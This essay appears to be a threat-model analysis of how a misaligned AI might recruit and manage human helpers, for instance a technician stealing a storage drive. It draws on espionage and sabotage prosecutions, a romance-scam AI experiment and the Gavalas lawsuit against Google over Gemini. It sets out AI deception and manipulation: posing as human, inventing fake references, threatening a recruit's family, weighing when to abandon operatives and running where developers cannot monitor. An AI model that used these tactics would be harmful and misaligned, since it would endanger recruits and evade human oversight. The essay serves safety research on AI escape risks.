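| A third party with a contract | Courts enforce the contract | Courts will not enforce a contract for a theft |
| Compensation after a deception | The company keeps records and wants to pay | A recruiter that deceived him has no wish to pay |
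| A record of kept promises | Others can see that the company paid | A covert recruiter hides what it has done |

People have begun to build such a record. In an experiment described in Transformer, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of the AI company Anthropic let the model Claude 3 Opus object to tasks, in some cases offering up to $4,000 for causes it chose. It accepted more than 75% of the time, and they donated $4,000. Offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering to pass its objections to Fish, but future AIs can read that the researchers paid.

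These remedies all assume an institution that wants to be trusted and can say so in public. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* also recommends favouring deals that each side can check soon. For the technician, that would again mean being paid before he does anything.

As an exception to its advice on honesty, Redwood Research thinks companies may reasonably fake the kinds of offers that criminals or foreign adversaries might make to AIs, so that AIs learn to distrust such offers. Police could do the same to human recruits by posing as AIs seeking recruits. The technician would then have to consider whether the recruiter was an honest AI, a lying AI or a detective.

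### Why lying costs so little

An AI can make a false promise of protection with very little effort, and it faces consequences only if someone discovers the lie and can act on it. The operation's secrecy makes that less likely. A betrayed operative usually does not know who the other operatives are, and to warn them he would have to admit to a crime.

If the technician asks to speak to people the AI has protected before, the AI can invent them. During the UK government's tests, an agent created several fake people to put pressure on one software maintainer. Inventing grateful former operatives would be no harder, and they would have a good excuse for refusing to give their real names or meet the technician.

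In false-flag recruitment, the recruiter poses as someone else and so does not need to build a reputation of its own. In September 2009, an FBI agent phoned Stewart Nozette, an American scientist who had worked on secret government programmes, and claimed to be from Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. They met at a hotel in Washington, where Nozette offered to answer questions about American satellites for money, agreed to supply information regularly and asked for an Israeli passport. He then left classified information in a post office box and collected cash from the FBI, which arrested him that October. He pleaded guilty to attempted espionage in 2011 and was sentenced the following year to 13 years in prison for that and for earlier fraud and tax offences. Prosecutors did not accuse Israel of any wrongdoing.

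Nozette requested a passport from a man who falsely claimed to work for Israel. The request would have made sense if the claim had been true, because a government can issue passports. An AI could make the same false claim without sending anyone to meet the recruit, if the recruit was content to talk online.

### When it pays to look after him

Abandoning an operative can still be a mistake. Connolly's go-between, Kevin Weeks, testified against him, and the technician could give the police his messages and payment details. Let C again be the cost of protection, X the AI's expected loss if he talks, t₁ the chance that he talks if the AI abandons him, and t₀ the chance that he talks if it protects him. An AI that cares only about results, and has no other recruits to impress, protects him when

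C < (t₁ − t₀)X

Suppose protecting an operative costs $100,000 and lowers the chance that he talks from 70% to 30%. The AI then protects him only if X, its expected loss if he talks, is above $250,000. If the AI values its own survival at $100 million and his information has a 1% chance of getting it caught, X is $1 million and it should protect him. If it abandons its old accounts and the chance falls to 0.1%, X is only $100,000 and it should not protect him.

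The AI's reason to protect the operative may therefore disappear within days. Even if the AI does protect him, he may talk if prosecutors offer him enough, as Flemmi eventually did.

The technician could try to increase X by keeping copies of everything and threatening to hand them over if the AI abandons him. This might work for a while, but he couldn't carry out the threat without confessing.

The AI could respond with a threat of its own. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use" because it supports extortion as well as cooperation. If the AI could convince the technician that it had bound itself to pay for his lawyer, it could also convince him that it had bound itself to harm his family if he spoke to the police. The threat might keep him silent without the AI having to pay to protect him.

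## Whether recruits ask about safety: people hired online by Russia and Iran

An AI would not need a believable promise of safety, or a threat, if the people it hired never asked what would happen to them if they were caught. In recent years, Russia and Iran have hired people through messaging apps to photograph buildings, start fires and in some cases plan killings. These recruits often never meet their handlers, which makes them the closest human parallel to people working for an AI.

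### A warehouse fire in London

Late on 20 March 2024, Jakeem Rose splashed petrol around two warehouses in East London and lit it. Nii Kojo Mensah filmed him and streamed the video live to a man in Leicester. The businesses in the warehouses shipped goods to Ukraine, including satellite equipment. Sixty firefighters fought the fire, which caused about £1.3 million of damage. There were flats a few metres away, but nobody was hurt.

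The man in Leicester was Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old cocaine dealer. According to the judge's sentencing remarks in the Central Criminal Court's *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (2025), he joined a Telegram channel in June 2023 that was connected with the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation that Britain banned as a terrorist group that September. Two anonymous profiles called "Privet Bot" and "Lucky Strike" offered him money for "missions", and he began telling online contacts that he worked for a private military company. An AI could have sent him every message from Privet Bot that the remarks describe.

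Earl offered the job to an online contact, Jake Reeves, who recruited his friend Mensah. Mensah then brought in Rose and Ugnius Asmena. The sentences below include time on licence (supervised release). Earl's sentence also covers drug dealing and plans for further attacks, and Reeves's also covers agreeing to take more money from Wagner.

| Person and age at the time | Part in the fire | Money offered | Money received | Sentence |
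|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dylan Earl, 20 | Organised it for Wagner | Not stated | €5,000 in cryptocurrency, by his own account | 23 years |
| Jake Reeves, 22 | Recruited Mensah | £8,000 | Earl told him he would get nothing | 13 years |
| Nii Kojo Mensah, 21 | Planned the trip and filmed the fire | £20,000 | No evidence of any | 10 years |
| Jakeem Rose, 21 | Lit the fire | Not stated | Not stated | 9 years 10 months, including 10 months for carrying a knife |
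| Ugnius Asmena, 19 | Found a driver and waited in the car | Not stated | Not stated | 8 years |

In her remarks, the judge, Mrs Justice Cheema-Grubb, does not mention anyone offering these men a lawyer, a hiding place or a way out of the country, or any of the men asking for one. The only precaution she describes at the scene is a large knife, which she concluded Rose had brought in case of trouble or to help him get away. He dropped it during the attack.

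The men did not secure their pay either. Mensah reported to Earl twenty minutes after the fire started and soon began pressing him for the money. Wagner's people thought the job was clumsy and apparently refused to pay the full fee. Half the money in advance would have been much easier to ask for than a safe house, but there is no sign that Mensah or Reeves got even that.

Earl did discuss the danger when he planned his next job, an attack on a restaurant and a wine shop in Mayfair that belonged to a Russian dissident. He offered the work to Ashton Evans, a 19-year-old in South Wales who bought cocaine from him. Earl warned him there would be a lot of "heat" and agreed that every spy agency would be looking for the culprits. He said Evans would have four or five minutes to get away, and offered him a full plan with satellite images.

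Evans worried that the crime would be "terror" level serious if people got hurt, so he asked whether a fire would do instead of an explosion. He agreed a price of £25,000, but the remarks do not show him asking what Earl or Wagner would do for him if police caught him. He later told police that he had only been stringing Earl along to get a refund on some bad drugs.

The sentencing remarks on the six Bulgarians and the reporting on the Latvian taxi driver Sergejs Sidorovs mention no promise of protection either.

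### Why they might not have asked

Part of the explanation is that some recruits did not know the purpose of the job. The prosecution accepted that Reeves, Mensah, Rose and Asmena learned only afterwards why someone wanted the warehouse burned. Reeves said that someone online had told him the target was a "bad person". But all four knew they were helping to set fire to a building at night, so they had good reason to worry about prison.

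They could not, however, judge how long the sentence might be. Cheema-Grubb ruled that the arson had a terrorist connection, and that this made the offence more serious even for those who had not known about it, though their ignorance counted in their favour. She compared them to a burglar hired to steal a locked case. If it turns out to contain medicine for a gravely ill person, his crime is worse than he realised, because he "takes the briefcase as he finds it". The data centre technician would be in a similar position if he did not know what the AI wanted the drive for, and he could greatly underestimate what he stands to lose.

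Reeves and Mensah were no more careful after they learned the truth. Reeves told a friend that he was in touch with someone who had jobs for Wagner that could lead to a terrorism prosecution. He kept discussing the Mayfair attacks with Earl and asked Mensah to find someone to carry out an explosion. The judge accepted that Reeves may have been trying to trick Earl into paying what he owed.

There is better evidence that the men gave little thought to getting caught. Mensah filmed his own crime and sent the video to someone else. Reeves boasted to a friend and sent him photographs of Earl's drugs. Police arrested Earl three weeks after the fire and Mensah nine days after that.

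Mensah has to serve nine years in custody. If he valued each year of freedom at only £10,000, he stood to lose £90,000, so a fee of £20,000 was worth the risk only if he thought the chance of getting caught was below about 22%. If he also saw only an even chance that Earl would pay, that threshold falls to about 11%. He may never have made any such estimate, but a recruit who doesn't think about arrest behaves much like one who has decided it won't happen.

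Three of the five had a well-documented need for money. Asmena was effectively homeless, Mensah was off work with a leg injury, and Reeves had a job at Gatwick airport but wanted money for ketamine. Some of this evidence comes from what the men told probation officers, to whom they had an obvious reason to seem desperate. Earl was not short of money. His phone held a picture of a cryptocurrency balance of £58,425, and the judge attributed his conduct to "simple and ugly greed". Need can explain why someone takes a bad job, but not why he doesn't ask for cash up front.

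A recruiter can also start with something harmless and raise the stakes gradually, so that the recruit never has an obvious moment to ask about protection. This fits some Iranian recruitment much better than the London case, where the first job that Reeves and Mensah took was already an arson that could have killed people. In October 2024, Israeli authorities announced the arrest of Vladislav Viktorson, a 30-year-old from a suburb of Tel Aviv. They said that a handler he had met online paid him for tasks that included spraying graffiti and burning cars, and that he eventually agreed to kill someone.

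The London evidence therefore mostly supports the idea that recruits neglect the risk of arrest and find the offer attractive because they need money. But it comes from men aged 19 to 22, and the judge thought some of them immature even for their age. The technician has a career and a home to lose, and he brought up prison as soon as the AI made its offer. A recruiter that needs a particular drive has to deal with whoever has access to it, and can't look for people who won't ask about the risk, as it could if it needed a building burned.

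### An Israeli who bargained

Some recruits do negotiate. Moti Maman, an Israeli businessman in his seventies, was smuggled into Iran twice in 2024 to meet intelligence officials, according to Israeli prosecutors. They discussed killing the prime minister, the defence minister or the head of Israel's internal security service. Maman asked for $1 million in advance. The Iranians refused but paid him €5,000 for attending. An Israeli court sentenced him to ten years in prison in 2025.

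He had come to Iran's attention through business contacts, so he isn't a pure example of online recruitment. Still, he asked for money up front, and the public account of the case doesn't show him asking for an escape route or a new home. The case also shows that a recruit who insists on better terms can be replaced, since the Iranians could keep looking for someone cheaper.

### What court records leave out

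All of these people were caught, and those who asked about safety may have been more careful in other ways too. Suppose that 50 out of 100 recruits ask about protection, and police catch 10% of them but 40% of the others. Then 25 recruits appear in court, five of whom asked. A count based on court records would put the share who ask at 20%, when it is actually 50%. People who asked, disliked the answer and turned the job down would not appear in court.

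The same bias affects judgements about whether recruits underestimate the risk. Someone who correctly put his chance of arrest at 10% and was unlucky ends up on trial just like someone who never thought about it. Mensah's video is better evidence of carelessness than his conviction is, because it was a foolish thing to do whether or not police caught him.

A judge's remarks also leave out conversations that have no bearing on the sentence, and some conversations no longer exist. Earl used Telegram, whose secret chats disappear from both phones when one side deletes them, and investigators never recovered many of his messages with Evans. Wagner could therefore have offered to get Earl to Russia without the offer appearing in the court's account. If it did make that offer, it could not help Earl once police had arrested him in England.

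### Trusting a machine that seems human

A recruit who does ask about safety has to decide whether to believe the answer. The best experiment on how much trust an AI can win over several days concerns romance scams, in which criminals befriend someone online and then persuade them to put money into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) compared an AI with human operators in the friendly conversations that come before the request for money.

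Researchers told volunteers that they would chat with two people on WhatsApp for a week, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One of the two was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which newer models have since superseded. It added typing errors and delays to its messages to seem human. The human partners had six hours of training, and both they and the AI followed a seven-day plan based on real scammers' methods. Thirty-two volunteers enrolled and 22 finished.

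In questionnaires at the end, participants reported trusting the AI more overall than the human operators (p = 0.007, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time). On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people), and the human operators persuaded 18% (about four).

The AI had a clear advantage in emotional trust and in how connected people felt to it. Its advantage in "reliableness", which is closer to what the technician needs to know about a promise of safety, was weaker and could more easily have been chance (p = 0.076). People may enjoy talking to someone without being confident that he will provide a lawyer when they need one.

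The experiment was also small, and installing an app is a much smaller step than committing a theft. The two partners recommended different apps, which might explain some of the gap. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that their human operators probably performed worse than professional scammers, who have months of practice. The result is good evidence that an AI can pass as a sympathetic friend for a week, but much weaker evidence that it would outperform an experienced recruiter.

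The volunteers were not much better at detecting the AI than the technician would be. Some had doubts, but almost all decided they were talking to a person. One asked whether his partner was using AI to write replies, and accepted the answer that the partner was typing between work projects. In a separate test, the researchers told three models to play a human character and asked each one five questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times apiece. No model admitted to being an AI in any of the 300 trials.

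The researchers also interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations, many of them victims of trafficking. They described how scammers let a target make small withdrawals from the fake investment, so that he sees money arrive before they ask for a large sum. An AI could likewise promptly pay a recruit's parking fine or small legal bill. The recruit would then have evidence that the AI keeps its promises, but only those that cost it very little.

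### Jonathan Gavalas and Gemini

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, knew that he was talking to an AI. He killed himself in October 2025, and in March 2026 his father sued Google, alleging that its chatbot Gemini had sent Gavalas on dangerous errands in the physical world. The Miami Herald's *Lawsuit* describes the allegations in detail.

According to the suit, Gavalas began using Gemini in August 2025 for things like shopping advice and video games. He was going through a divorce. Within weeks the chatbot was calling him its husband, and he came to believe that it was conscious and captive. It allegedly told him that federal agents were watching him and that his father worked for a foreign intelligence service, and advised him to buy weapons "off the books".

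According to the suit, Gemini sent him to a storage centre near Miami airport in late September to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot that would become its body, and encouraged him to stage a "catastrophic accident" there and destroy the evidence. O'Brien (2026), in *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*, reports that he went in tactical gear and carried knives, but no truck came. On 1 October, Gemini allegedly sent him back to collect a medical mannequin from a room he couldn't get into. He died the next day. According to the suit, the chatbot had told him that death would unite them.

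Google replied that the conversations were fantasy role-play. It said Gemini had made clear it was an AI and had referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline many times. Google says it designs Gemini not to encourage violence or self-harm, but admits that its models "are not perfect". The suit claims that Gavalas once asked whether this was role-play and that Gemini said no. The suit doesn't include full transcripts, so outsiders can't tell how the quoted messages fit into the conversations. By July 2026 Google was asking the court to dismiss the case, partly on free-speech grounds, according to MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026).

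If the allegations are accurate, danger was a large part of what motivated these errands, but Gemini offered him almost no protection. He thought that federal agents were already attacking him and the AI, which gave him a reason to act. The published accounts don't describe Gemini offering him a lawyer or a place to hide. It allegedly told him to destroy the evidence, which was a kind of advice on concealment but left all the work to him. When he reached the storage centre, Gemini allegedly told him that "the operational window is clear", which played down the risk but didn't promise him any protection.

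Nothing in these accounts suggests that Gemini had a plan of its own that needed a helper, and the robot did not exist. The case is therefore poor evidence of what a misaligned AI would try to do, but better evidence of what a person might do for one. Gavalas allegedly made two trips of about 90 minutes each without pay. The family's lawyer says he had no history of mental illness, unlike Jaswant Singh Chail, who took a crossbow to Windsor after his chatbot encouraged him. But Gavalas was in serious distress, and few people in his position would have done the same.

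The suit also alleges that Google's systems flagged his account 38 times in five weeks without restricting it. The lawyer told O'Brien he didn't know whether any human reviewer had seen the most alarming conversations. A developer that reads such flags could interrupt an AI recruiter before anyone reached the storage centre, unless the AI was running where the developer couldn't monitor it.

### When the recruit knows it is an AI

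Most people might trust an AI less once they knew it was one, and with good reason, since its developers could shut it down at any time and it has no embassy to send recruits to. Gavalas's case suggests the opposite, but he reportedly thought the AI loved him, so his behaviour is weak evidence of how someone who regards it as software would act.

In a 2019 experiment, Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had people play a repeated game in which both players do well if they cooperate, but each can gain by cheating the other. Some played against a person and some against a program, and the researchers didn't always tell them the truth about which. The program was better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but only when they thought it was human. The program was much simpler than a modern chatbot and the stakes were small, but unlike the romance-scam experiment, the study directly tested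 the effect of disclosure.

Workers on RentAHuman accept paid errands from software that identifies itself as AI. But the website holds the money in escrow, so a worker can trust the website instead of the AI. No known experiment has tested whether people believe an AI that openly offers to protect them from the police.

Distrust of an AI's promise would change only some decisions. Suppose the technician gives a human recruiter's promise a 60% chance of holding and an AI's promise a 40% chance. If he thinks he has a 5% chance of getting caught, he needs to be more than 50% confident in the protection, so he accepts the human's offer and refuses the AI's. If he thinks the chance of getting caught is 2%, he accepts both offers, and if he thinks it is 30%, he refuses both.

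An AI that expected people to doubt its promises could pose as a human, as the AI in the romance-scam experiment did. It might also reveal that it is an AI only to people who would trust it more for that reason.

### Helpers who need no promise

Some people might help an AI because they sympathise with it. In March 2024, Privet Bot asked Earl for people "who are our kindred spirit", so Wagner evidently wanted sympathisers as well as people who would work for money. Earl sometimes expressed support for Russia's war, but the judge thought he might have been playing a role.

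An AI's sympathisers might think it is conscious and mistreated by its developers. The complaint in the Gavalas case alleges that Gemini convinced Gavalas he "had been chosen to lead a war" to free it (quoted in Wallman, *Read the lawsuit alleging Google A.I. chatbot coached Florida man to suicide*). A man who believes that the AI is his wife and that he is rescuing her has no reason to ask about legal fees.

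Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, lost his job after speaking up for an AI that had apparently not promised him any protection. In 2022 he told the Washington Post that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and said he had put it in touch with a lawyer. Google suspended him and then fired him for breaking its confidentiality rules. He acted openly and stole nothing, so he may well have refused to smuggle out a storage drive. But he was a technically trained employee with access to the system, the kind of person who would be most useful to an AI.

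People who would take a serious risk for an AI without payment are probably rare, and the AI needs one with access to its target. Suppose it talks to 10 million people and one in 100,000 would take that risk. That gives it 100 willing helpers. If one person in 10,000 works at the data centre it wants to rob, and sympathy for the AI is unrelated to where people work, there is about a 1% chance that any of the 100 can reach the drive. The odds would be better if people who work with AI systems are more likely to become attached to them, and better still if the AI could use any of several hundred data centres.

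Sympathisers can also be hard to direct, because they act on their own idea of what the AI needs. Lemoine thought LaMDA needed public attention, which a covert recruiter would want to avoid.
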